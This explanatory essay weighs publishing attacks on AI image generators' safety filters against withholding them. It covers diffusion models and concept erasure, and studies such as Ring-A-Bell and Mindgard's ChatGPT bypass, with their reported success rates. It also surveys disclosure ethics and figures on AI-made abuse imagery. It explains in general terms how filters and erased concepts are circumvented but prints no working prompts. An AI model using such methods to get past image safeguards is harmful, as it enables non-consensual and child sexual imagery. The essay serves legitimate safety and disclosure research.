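# Publishing attacks on the safety filters of AI image generators: misuse risks and responsible disclosure

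## Image generators, their safety filters and the tools that test them

A text-to-image model is an AI model that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on huge collections of pictures from the internet, including pornography and gore. Without safeguards, a model can therefore produce sexual, violent or hateful images on request. Some of these are non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent.

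The most familiar safeguard is the safety filter, which checks the prompt or the finished image and blocks prohibited content. Researchers at universities and security companies write software to find ways past these filters. Developers can use the findings to repair their filters, but other people can use them to make the prohibited images. Researchers disagree about how much of their findings to publish.

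### From noise to picture

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models, including the Stable Diffusion family, which much of the safety research has studied. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures. It then adjusts the model until the model predicts that noise well from the noisy picture, its caption and a number indicating how much noise was added.

To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. At each step the model predicts the noise in the current image, the program removes some of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the model. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) write in *TRCE* that the outlines of the main regions usually appear early and the details of particular objects come later. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

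The prompt has its effect at every step. The model makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, and $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. The term in brackets isolates the prompt's contribution. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 strengthens that contribution, so the image follows the prompt more closely. This is called classifier-free guidance. One way of removing a concept from a model, described below, uses the bracketed term with its sign reversed.

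Not every generator is a diffusion model of this kind. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as a native part of the company's multimodal GPT-4o model and a new approach compared with its earlier DALL·E 3 series. The mathematics in this section applies to Stable Diffusion and related models, while the overview of safeguards applies more generally.

### Where the safeguards sit

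A developer can intervene in the training data, at the prompt, in the model itself, or at the finished image.

Selecting the training data is the most expensive option and sounds like the most thorough. The developers of Stable Diffusion filtered explicit images out of the training set for version 2.0. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that this training took 150,000 hours of computation on graphics processors. They ran 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. That reduction is real but small for a complete retraining, and users also complained that picture quality had suffered.

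Checks on the prompt and on the finished image require far fewer resources. A prompt check may match keywords or use a classifier, a small model that sorts text into allowed and prohibited. An image check sorts pictures in the same way. *SafeGuider* (2025) groups both as external defences because they work independently of the image model, which makes them easy to add to a hosted service or an open-source one. They work less well on content unlike their training examples, a problem that *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) calls under-generalization.

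*When Safety Collides* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of safeguard that work inside the model. A developer can edit the weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights alone and steer each denoising step away from harmful content as the picture forms. Steering needs no retraining, but it is part of the program that runs the model, so anyone who controls that program can leave it out.

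Large commercial systems combine several of these. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, is a good example. (A system card is a developer's public account of a system's risks, safeguards and tests. OpenAI brought out Images 2.6 on 4 November, as ETV Bharat reported in *Images 2.6* (2026), so the card describes a very recent system but no longer the newest.) OpenAI filters the training data, with classifiers that look for explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. After that come the layers that the company names:

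- Upstream Refusals: a language model checks the request before it goes to the image generator, and the system refuses requests that break policy.
- Downstream Blocking: a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about a prompt's intent and about its content policies, monitors the generator. Under "input blocking" it checks all text and any pictures that the user has supplied for editing. Under "output blocking" it checks the result before the user sees it.

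OpenAI also reviews activity after the fact. Its account of biological misuse says that it suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. The company also adds provenance metadata and an invisible watermark to its images, which help others find out where an image came from but don't prevent anyone from making it.

OpenAI tested its image models and their safeguards together, using prompts it had written to provoke violations. Sunburst, the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models, returned a safe picture for 77.0% of the prompts. The safeguards blocked 21.9%, and a prohibited image would have reached the user for 1.09%. That last rate was 1.41% for Flare, the faster model, and 1.64% for the older Images 2.0, but the differences are not statistically significant.

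The results differed sharply by subject. For hateful content, Sunburst gave a safe picture 87.7% of the time, which left little to block. For sexual content, the category that worries people most about these generators, it gave a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and blocking accounted for 89.1%. Nearly all of the protection against sexual content therefore came from checks around the model, which OpenAI can keep in place because it runs the servers.

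### Removing a concept from the model

Concept removal, or concept erasure, changes or steers a model so that it no longer produces a given kind of content. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example and still a standard point of comparison. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, includes it among its baselines.

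The idea begins with a statement about probabilities. Let $\theta^*$ stand for the original model, $\theta$ for the edited one, $x$ for an image and $c$ for the unwanted concept. The edited model should satisfy

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The numerator is how likely the original model was to make the image. The denominator is how likely the image is to show the concept. The more plainly an image shows the concept, the larger the denominator and the rarer the image becomes. The exponent $\eta$ sets how severe the penalty is.

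Nobody can train on that expression directly. But Bayes' rule gives $P(c \mid x) = P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$, and a diffusion model's noise predictions can stand in for the slopes of the log-probabilities. The term $P(c)$ drops out, since it does not depend on the image. What remains is a training target. In the shorthand below, a star marks the original model's predictions, the subscript shows the prompt ($c$ for the concept, $\varnothing$ for none), and all the predictions are for the same noisy image at the same step:

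$$\epsilon_c \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon^*_\varnothing - \eta\,[\epsilon^*_c - \epsilon^*_\varnothing]$$

The left side is the edited model's noise prediction when the prompt names the concept. The first term on the right is the original model's prediction with no prompt, which serves as a neutral baseline. The bracketed term, which also appears in ordinary guidance, is the part of the original model's prediction due to the concept. ESD multiplies this term by $\eta$ and subtracts it, whereas guidance adds it.

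Suppose that at one point in the image the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 when prompted with the concept, so the concept adds 0.3. Guidance with $\alpha = 2$ would double that difference and raise the prediction to 0.8. ESD with $\eta = 1$ instead subtracts 0.3 from the no-prompt prediction, which sets the target at −0.1. A model that meets this target moves away from the concept when a user asks for it.

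Training needs two copies of the model, one frozen and one that the program adjusts. The adjustable copy produces a half-finished image for the concept, the frozen copy predicts the noise in that image with and without the concept, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. It then changes the adjustable copy slightly to reduce the squared difference between that copy's own prediction and the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times. They collected no pictures, because the frozen copy already contains the necessary information about the concept. *CRCE* (2025) praises this efficiency but notes that the method ignores how the concept relates to neighbouring ones.

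The effect depends on which weights the program adjusts. The words of the prompt enter the network through its cross-attention layers. Editing only those layers removes a concept mainly when the prompt names it, which suits removing one artist's style. To remove nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it, Gandikota and colleagues edited the other layers.

On the 4,703 test prompts, the count of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. This beat the 417 of the retrained version 2.0 at a tiny fraction of the cost. Raising $\eta$ removes more, but it damages the model's pictures of unrelated things. Gandikota and colleagues measured the damage by asking how often an image classifier still recognised ordinary objects in the edited model's output:

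| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Some concepts are harder to erase than others. When researchers erased whole classes of object from an image generator, the share of images that a classifier recognized as the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but for "church" it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The edited model still generated church buildings, but without the crosses.

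Gandikota and colleagues overstated their result when they claimed that nobody could circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights. Two years later Chen and colleagues judged that the existing erasure methods still did not prevent sexual images effectively enough, largely because the methods target particular keywords and a concept covers more than its keywords. Researchers have since built many successors, some for newer models. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), for example, describes a version of the ESD target for flow-matching models, which predict a velocity where older models predict noise.

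### Hosted services and open-weight models

A hosted service, such as ChatGPT Images, is an image generator that runs on the developer's own servers. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* reports that, by OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT Images generates about 4 billion images a week. If OpenAI changes a filter, the change applies to every later request. The company can also withdraw the model or close an account.

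An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter, so its developer cannot recall it after release. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a simple filter for sexual images, but as Gandikota and colleagues point out, users could easily disable it because the code and weights were both public. Releasing version 2.0 could not change the copies of version 1.4 that people already had, so anyone who preferred the older behaviour could keep using them.

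Whether a model is hosted or open-weight affects whether a fix can reach users, so the distinction matters to nearly every argument about disclosure. The operator of a hosted service who is warned about a weakness may be able to fix it for everyone before it becomes public. The developer of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, with its own filters, can protect its customers but not people who run the same files at home.

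This is also why concept removal is appealing. It changes the model's weights, so the safeguard is part of the files that users download, whereas a bundled filter is separate and users can switch it off. An edit that withstood attempts to undo or bypass it would be one of the few safeguards a developer could build into an open-weight model before release.

### What the testing tools measure

A red-teaming tool is software that searches for inputs on which a model's safeguards fail. In security work, a red team is a group that plays the attacker. Chen and colleagues say the purpose of these tools is to find security vulnerabilities in models. A tool requires some form of access to a model and a description of the prohibited content to test for. It returns the inputs that worked, the resulting images, and usually a score.

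The score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce prohibited content. A person or classifier, called the judge, decides whether each image breaks the rules. The rate means very little without a stated judge, and the choice of denominator matters almost as much.

The test in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows why. It used prompts that OpenAI had prepared in advance, not a search tool, but the arithmetic is the same. The system generated 3,112 images. An automated grader, whose verdict was the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of them broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of these, and the prompt check caught 60 more that the image check had missed. That left 27:

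27 prohibited images missed ÷ 3,112 images generated = 0.9%

27 prohibited images missed ÷ 685 prohibited images = 3.9%

The first line is an attack success rate in the sense used here. The second is the filters' miss rate, which can change quite differently. OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons before generating an image and which the company had trained to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. In that mode the filters missed 58 prohibited images out of 6,944 generated, an attack success rate of 0.8%. But only 464 of the generated images were prohibited, so the filters' miss rate was 12.5%. Users are about as likely to see a prohibited image in either mode, even though thinking mode looks three times worse when judged by the miss rate.

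Rates from different tests are not directly comparable. OpenAI reported a rate of 0.9% for Images 2.0 in April 2026, but 1.64% in September, when it was the baseline for Images 2.5. The prompts or the grading had presumably changed. Judges also make mistakes. Both tests used deliberately hostile prompts, so neither figure shows how often ordinary users encounter such images.

### Publishing what the tools find

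Work on these tools is dual-use research, meaning its results can serve both protection and harm. An input that defeats a filter helps the developer test it, but other people can use the same input to generate the images the filter is meant to block.

Full disclosure means publishing the weakness with everything others need to reproduce it, which for a red-teaming tool would include the code and the successful inputs. Withholding means keeping back the finding, or at least the details that would let a reader repeat the attack. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and publishing after an agreed delay, called an embargo. The security company Mindgard followed this order with a weakness in ChatGPT's image safeguards. According to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), Mindgard discovered the problem on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and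 published 22 days later, on 19 February. Researchers who choose coordinated disclosure must still decide how much to publish when the embargo ends, and many publish only in part, for instance giving the success rate and the general nature of the weakness but not the inputs.

People disagree about whether a researcher who can defeat an image generator's safety filter should publish the method in full, withhold it, or tell the developer first and publish in part. Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a possible injury to the person in a fake sexual image against the benefit of better safeguards for everyone. Much of it is about facts, including whether the reported success rates are accurate and the degree of uplift, meaning how much a publication adds to what a person bent on misuse could already do. It also depends on whether developers repair the weaknesses reported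 to them, whether the repairs last, and whether researchers can test and report without breaking the law or losing their accounts. A rule that asks researchers to approach the developer first is of little use if doing so puts them at risk.

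## The case for publishing attacks in full

Some researchers publish their attacks in full, or nearly so. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) released the code for Ring-A-Bell, the red-teaming tool they introduced in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, and printed some of the successful prompts, though they blurred the pictures. They concede that their method "could be misused by a malicious actor", but argue that it can also test for that risk in advance and so reduce it.

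Hsu and colleagues tested Ring-A-Bell on four online services (Midjourney, DALL·E 2, Gen-2 and a hosted version of Stable Diffusion XL) and on seven safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion. Three of the seven, including the erasure method ESD, had edited weights, and the other four relied on steering. The nudity test used 95 prompts, with one picture for each, and an automatic detector checked the pictures. ESD produced nudity for 12 of the original prompts and 34 of Ring-A-Bell's versions. The strictest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, one of the steering methods, went from 2 to 40.

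These results date from 2023, and developers have since replaced the models tested. For the online services, Hsu and colleagues gave examples and a measure of how much each prompt had to change, but no success rate. They do not say whether they told any of the companies about their findings, before or after publication.

Researchers who publish these attacks say they aim to expose the risks of current safeguards. They reason that anyone can already exploit the weaknesses, and that developers can fix them only once somebody has revealed them. Several arguments support this view, and they don't all justify publishing the same material.

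### Safeguards that promise too much

Someone who builds a product on an image generator has to decide how far to trust its safeguards, often based only on the developer's claims, which can be wrong. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) examined seven ways of removing concepts from these models, all from the first nine months of that year. One was ESD, for which Gandikota and colleagues had claimed too much. Pham and colleagues recovered the "erased" concepts from all seven without changing the models' weights, and concluded that this kind of erasure gives "a false sense of security". Their test assumed that the attacker had the model's files, so the results apply more to open-weight models than to hosted services. But many of the methods' inventors had released their edited models for download, and anyone who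 had put one into a product needed to know that the erased concepts could be recovered.

A safeguard can fail even without an attack. In the Ring-A-Bell experiments, Stable Diffusion produced nudity for 58.95% of the original prompts with a safeguard called Concept Ablation and for 52.63% with no safeguard, so a company that relied on Concept Ablation to prevent nudity would have had no protection.

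Stable Diffusion's filter had a different problem, which was that outsiders couldn't tell what it did. It blocked any picture too similar to one of 17 concepts. The code was public, but the developers had stored the concepts as strings of numbers and had not documented the filter. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out 15 of the concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The filter did not check for violence or gore, and even sexual images could get past it easily.

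Rando and colleagues complain that this secrecy kept application developers from assessing the risk and adding protection. A company that knew the filter didn't cover violence could have installed a separate filter for it. The Ring-A-Bell results support their complaint. Adding Stable Diffusion's filter to ESD cut the tool's success rate from 35.79% to 9.47% on nudity, but only from 54% to 49.2% on violence.

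The secrecy also achieved little, because a plain-language list of the concepts was already online, as Rando and colleagues learned after publishing. They had shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and with the researchers who had integrated the model at Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models. Both groups agreed that the filter was far from perfect and explained that they had hidden the concepts to spare users from explicit terms. Rando and colleagues call this a valid point but think the drawbacks of secrecy outweigh it. They want developers to document their safeguards openly and to keep a public list of known weaknesses, as the software industry does.

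This is a strong argument for publishing findings, but a weaker one for publishing working attacks. Once a company learns that its existing filter doesn't cover violence, it can install one that does without seeing a list of prompts. Supporters of full disclosure have to explain why publishing the finding alone isn't enough.

### Checking and comparing

One argument for publishing attacks in full is that nobody can check a finding published without its supporting materials. *VisInject* (2026) gives this reason for releasing its images, code and data. The paper studies attacks that slightly alter a picture to manipulate a model that reads it. Its main result is that the altered pictures made small open models output the attacker's chosen content only about 0.2% of the time, far less than earlier success rates would suggest. With the materials, readers can check this criticism of earlier work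 instead of taking it on trust, so full release can expose exaggerated claims about attacks as well as about safeguards.

Full publication also lets researchers put several defences through the same test. *CIPHER* (2026) reports that earlier attack studies often used different data, models, filters and judges, which makes it hard to tell which weaknesses remain, so it reproduces the attacks under one protocol. Hsu and colleagues had already made some comparisons by running the public code of rival tools, including SneakyPrompt. Against ESD, Ring-A-Bell succeeded more often than P4D by one way of counting successes (35.79% to 21.05%) but less often by another (55.79% to 66.31%).

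Others have since used Ring-A-Bell's code to test the attack. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran it against five concept-removal methods, using 200 prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its filters off. The table gives the share of prompts that produced nudity, as judged by a separate classifier.

| Concept-removal method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
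| UCE | 6% | 32% |
| ESD | 46% | 55% |
| MACE | 12% | 2% |
| SPM | 46% | 60% |
| Receler | 26% | 61% |

MACE did much better than the others, and Ring-A-Bell's prompts produced less nudity from it than the original prompts did. When Komaei Koma and colleagues also required the picture to match the request and meet a minimum quality standard, Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell to zero against all five methods. They had an interest in that result because they were presenting a rival tool, but the code is public, so others can repeat the test.

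Separately reported figures can't replace such a test. ESD's rate without an attack is 46% here, but it was 12.63% with the prompts and judge that Hsu and colleagues used. Anyone choosing between two removal methods needs to see both tested against the same attack, and an attack can't serve as that common test if its inventors keep it to themselves.

### Pressure on developers

Developers may also need public pressure to fix weaknesses. In *Schneier: Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls that software companies used to ignore weaknesses that researchers reported privately, and sometimes threatened legal action. When researchers announced a weakness but withheld the details, the companies called it theoretical. Schneier says companies started fixing weaknesses only after researchers published complete details. He argues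 that a weakness hurts a product's users much more than it hurts the company, so the company has little reason to fix it until it faces bad publicity.

Image generators seem to fit this explanation even better than ordinary software. The person shown in a fake sexual picture may never have used the service that made it, so she can't punish the company by switching to a competitor. Bad press may be one of the few consequences the developer faces.

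Schneier accepts that researchers should give a company some warning, but he thinks the warning works only because the threat of full publication is behind it. He is close to the supporters of coordinated disclosure on timing, except that he would eventually publish all the details. His history is a practitioner's recollection, without figures, and it concerns software that companies were able to patch.

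He also argues that the public has a right to know. Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, discusses two court cases about researchers who found flaws in public-transport fare cards. He sides with a Dutch court, which held that the damage to the manufacturer came from selling a flawed chip, not from the article about it. He says companies build only as much security as their customers know to ask for. His other essay applies the same reasoning to governments, arguing that voters cannot judge a government's security measures if the failures are secret.

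Lawmakers deciding whether to require filters on image generators need this information, and so do ordinary users, who may want to know what a filter blocks as well as what it misses. Rando and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts to generate a harmless picture of Donald Trump at a swimming pool, but none of the equivalent pictures of Joe Biden. People could debate that bias only after someone had found it. Here too, though, the public mostly needs the results and an honest account of the test, rather than the tool.

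### Weaknesses that others will find

Publishing the tool itself is easier to defend if the people who would misuse it can find the weakness anyway. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes an automated way of getting language models to produce harmful text, uses this argument to defend disclosing the research in full. In their ethics statement, the researchers wrote that the techniques were easy to implement, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would have discovered them eventually. They considered the extra harm small "for the time being" because hand-made attacks were already circulating, but they expected the risks to grow as people gave language models more autonomy. They told the affected companies before publishing.

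At least one good example of rediscovery comes from language models. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, helped find a way to extract part of a model that a company was running on its own servers. The resulting paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), states that the vulnerability "exists whether or not we report on it" and cites another team that had found the same thing. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) adds that the other team went public only a week after his own. Keeping the flaw secret would have gained very little time. But the other team were also researchers, and the companies had protections in place before Carlini's team published, so the episode is good evidence against keeping a flaw secret indefinitely but not much evidence about publishing without warning.

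*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of published attacks, defends itself with a similar argument that a clear overview of the field helps defenders more than attackers, who could read several dozen papers anyway. That is plausible for attackers willing to do that reading. Other people might want a prohibited picture but lack the skill or patience to find a weakness, and a finished tool could help them much more. The survey leaves out harmful prompts and attack code.

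### Flaws that nobody can patch

Carlini's essay is also the broadest defence of attack research. He admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it, but also thinks the work is important because "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken". He was replying to criticism from Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. Zhao's group had built Glaze, which adds noise to artists' pictures so that models trained on them perform poorly, and Carlini had helped break it.

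For Carlini, whether to publish an attack immediately depends mainly on how easily somebody can patch the flaw. When he and his colleagues found that they could extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing, since the company could change its own service. With Glaze he saw no point in waiting for a repair, because artists can't recall copies of protected pictures they have already put online, and delay would lead more artists to rely on a protection that didn't work. He did send Zhao's group a draft so that they could check it for errors.

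By this standard, Ring-A-Bell's two kinds of target call for different treatment. The companies behind the four online services could have changed their filters, so Carlini's approach would have been to tell them before publishing. The concept-removal methods are closer to Glaze, since nobody could recall the edited models people had already downloaded. Early publication could at least warn others not to adopt them.

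In another of Carlini's examples, however, he kept quiet about a flaw for four years. As a student at Berkeley, he found a serious flaw in the university's enrolment system that would have let him change other students' enrolment. It was simple to patch in principle, but the people who had built the system had left and nobody remained who could do it. He reasoned that publicity would protect no one, because students had to use the system and no other university was going to copy it.

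The case for publishing an attack also depends on whether people can use the news to protect themselves. Artists can stop relying on Glaze, and a company can turn down an edited model, but the person in a fake sexual picture can't do anything comparable. I expect the case for immediate publication to be strongest when a safeguard is new and few people have adopted it, because an early warning can still change many decisions.

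### From exposing a risk to reducing it

The justification that Hsu and colleagues gave in 2023 has since become routine. Komaei Koma and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they expose vulnerabilities to strengthen systems, not to enable misuse. They say they left out some implementation details, urge developers to use the findings responsibly, and call for a balance between innovation and responsibility. *JANUS* (2026), another attack paper, makes the same points in very similar words. Neither statement explains how the findings would lead to a fix.

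Other recent papers discuss the risk more openly. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) acknowledges that the weaknesses it describes lower the barrier to misuse. *PAST2HARM* (2026) accepts that publication could enable misuse but judges that the value of a standard, reproducible benchmark outweighs this. Both withhold some material, as does *Mind the Gap* (2026), which promises to release its core code publicly but to share its scripts for attacking commercial services only with verified researchers. Many researchers evidently accept the argument for publishing but do not disclose everything.

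A risk may well exist before anyone publishes, but publishing reduces it only if developers act on what they read and people bent on misuse gain little from it. Schneier comes close to this point when he writes that supporters of secrecy assume hackers can't find flaws on their own and companies will fix flaws the public hasn't heard about. He rejects both assumptions. Even if he is right, companies that ignore secret flaws might ignore public ones too, and the fact that some attackers can find a flaw doesn't mean that most of them already have.

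A little arithmetic shows how the two premises depend on each other. Suppose that people use a weakness to make $h_0$ prohibited images a month if nobody publishes it, and $h_1$ a month if somebody does. Suppose also that the weakness stays open for $T_0$ months without publication and $T_1$ months with it. Publication reduces the number of images made through that weakness only if

$$h_1 T_1 < h_0 T_0$$

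If publicity shortens the wait for a repair from twelve months to three, publication reduces total misuse as long as the monthly rate of misuse increases less than fourfold before the repair. If the developer never repairs the weakness, publication doesn't shorten the period of misuse, so any increase in the rate is a net loss. This is the case for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The calculation leaves out some benefits, such as better safeguards in later models and companies avoiding a poorly protected one, but those also depend on somebody acting on the information.

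Both premises are open to doubt. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* predicted that its printed examples would soon stop working because the companies had been told, but said it was unclear whether the underlying problem could be solved. Researchers who introduce a new attack also have a reason to stress how much better it is than the old ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that publishing it adds little for abusers. Hsu and colleagues, for example, describe Ring-A-Bell as practical because any user could generate prompts automatically and then use them on online services.

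## The case for withholding attacks

Hsu and colleagues claim that any user could run Ring-A-Bell, a red-teaming tool, and take its prompts to an online service. If they are right, that is a reason to keep such a tool private. Supporters of withholding fear that a published attack will help people make prohibited images before it helps anyone stop them, and that sometimes no adequate defence will follow.

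Most of the argument for withholding attacks comes from the general literature on dangerous research, but its main writers stop short of recommending silence. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogues ways true information can do harm but sets no policy. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, discuss AI-made pictures, sound, video and text, and say they are not arguing for any specific approach to release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, go further, tentatively concluding that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. All three works predate current image generators, so applying them to safety filters takes some care.

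Lohn and Hoffman (2022) report in *Securing AI* that the British government does not disclose flaws in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees "no security benefit in fixing a single vulnerability in inherently vulnerable software". Applying that reasoning to image filters would mean disclosing almost no attacks.

Criminal law offers another near parallel. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, Britain has acted against the guidance that offenders use to exploit AI, and a proposed EU directive would criminalise instructions intended to facilitate child sexual abuse. The EU proposal depends on intent, so it targets manuals for offenders rather than papers written to improve filters.

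Researchers who withhold usually do something much milder than any of this, and keep back only the code or the prompts.

### The harm at stake

In 2025, IWF analysts confirmed 4,586 still images as realistic AI-generated child sexual abuse, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images they recorded that year. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* also reports 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024.

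Press reports often give only the combined total of 8,029, which the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) describes as a 14% increase on 2024. But the IWF's two-year count of 15,036 implies about 7,000 still images in 2024, so still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos multiplied. The IWF suggests that some offenders may have switched to video as open-source video models became available.

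The number of still images then rose again. The IWF (2026) announced on 5 October that its analysts had found more of them in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the half-year figure as 6,310. The monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025, a low year for stills, but only 1.8 times that of 2024. The share of images in the least severe of three legal categories rose from 62% to 88%, according to Metro's *AI-kinderporno wordt een steeds groter probleem* (2026).

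These counts depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. They also don't separate images made by defeating a filter from images made with an open-weight model whose filter was missing or switched off. They show how serious the harm is, but not how much attack research contributes to it.

Some victims come forward themselves through Report Remove, a British service that lets children ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 contained illegal material. Not all fakes are made with AI, since ordinary editing software can also produce them. None of these figures covers adults, who also appear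 in fake sexual images.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a higher potential harm magnifies the effect of disclosure, whether that effect is good or bad. If publication would lead to a lasting repair, the severity of the abuse is a reason to publish.

### Three kinds of hazard

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea from which a capable person can work out the rest. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which arises when someone points to a particularly potent possibility, even one already in the open literature. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a long search for the best ones, and a publication that singles them out shortens that search.

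Ovadya and Whittlestone adapt this scheme to machine learning and add the product hazard, software that people can use directly for harm. Each hazard helps different people. A finished tool for defeating image filters would be a product hazard and would help people with little skill or only a weak motive, such as amusement. Working prompts or source code are a data hazard, which mostly helps people with some technical ability but no research team. A headline about a particular service's weak filter is an attention hazard, because it may reach people who hadn't thought of trying.

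Researchers can't always publish a finding without the attack, because sometimes the finding is enough to get past the filter. Rando and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion's filter did not check for violence, which tells any reader what the filter will let through. But a report that an automated search defeated a filter in some percentage of attempts gives readers a reason to distrust the filter without telling them how to beat it.

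Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher who withholds the code from the start probably runs less of this risk than one who releases it and then tries to take it down.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication is more useful to people who want to misuse a technology or to those who want to prevent misuse. Their answer depends on several factors, and for an image filter, some of these favor publishing an attack while others favor withholding it.

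One factor is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from each other. On this factor, the case for keeping filter attacks secret is weak. In September 2026 the company White Circle published tests in which an automated method got explicit images past the safeguards of OpenAI and Google models in about 13% of attempts. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (2026), White Circle used publicly available AI systems, and such attacks do not necessarily require deep expertise. If so, other people could have done the same. Shevlane and Dafoe would reply that one should consider everyone who might misuse a method, not only the most capable.

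They also reject the related excuse that some other research group will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to adopt. Suppose ten groups have found an attack. If each decides that its own paper adds nothing because the other nine will publish, all ten papers appear because of that assumption. If each asks what all ten should do, they may all hold back. But a single group can undo this restraint by publishing. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, so the rule protects people only where nearly every group follows it.

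The next factor is whether attackers could use what they read. Would-be abusers may never see an academic paper, may not understand it, or may lack the equipment to act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. The invented figures below illustrate this. Each row describes 100 people who want to get past a filter.

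| Skill | Would find a way alone | Could use a paper | Could use a finished tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0 | 5 | 80 |
| Moderate | 10 | 60 | 95 |
| Expert | 90 | 100 | 100 |

Subtracting the first column of figures from the second shows that the paper adds 5 beginners, 50 people of moderate skill and 10 experts. Releasing the tool as well adds another 75 beginners but no experts, because experts could write the code themselves. The case for withholding a tool is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding a paper, though it would weaken if beginners could already get past filters without help. Whether abusers actually use published research is a separate, factual question.

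The value of publication to defenders also depends on whether they would have known about the weakness anyway and whether they can use the information. Shevlane and Dafoe note that large technology companies employ many researchers and are often the most likely to find a problem independently. This suggests OpenAI learns less from a public attack than a small firm does if it has built a product on an open-weight model. Publication may also attract more people to work on a solution, which Shevlane and Dafoe count in its favour.

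The last factor is whether an effective fix exists and will spread. A warning accomplishes less if the weakness is fundamental to how a filter works or if attackers can adapt to each repair. A fix to a hosted service reaches every user, so this factor gives some support for publishing attacks on hosted services once the operator has had time to act. It gives very little support for publishing attacks on open-weight models, because a fix does not reach every copy.

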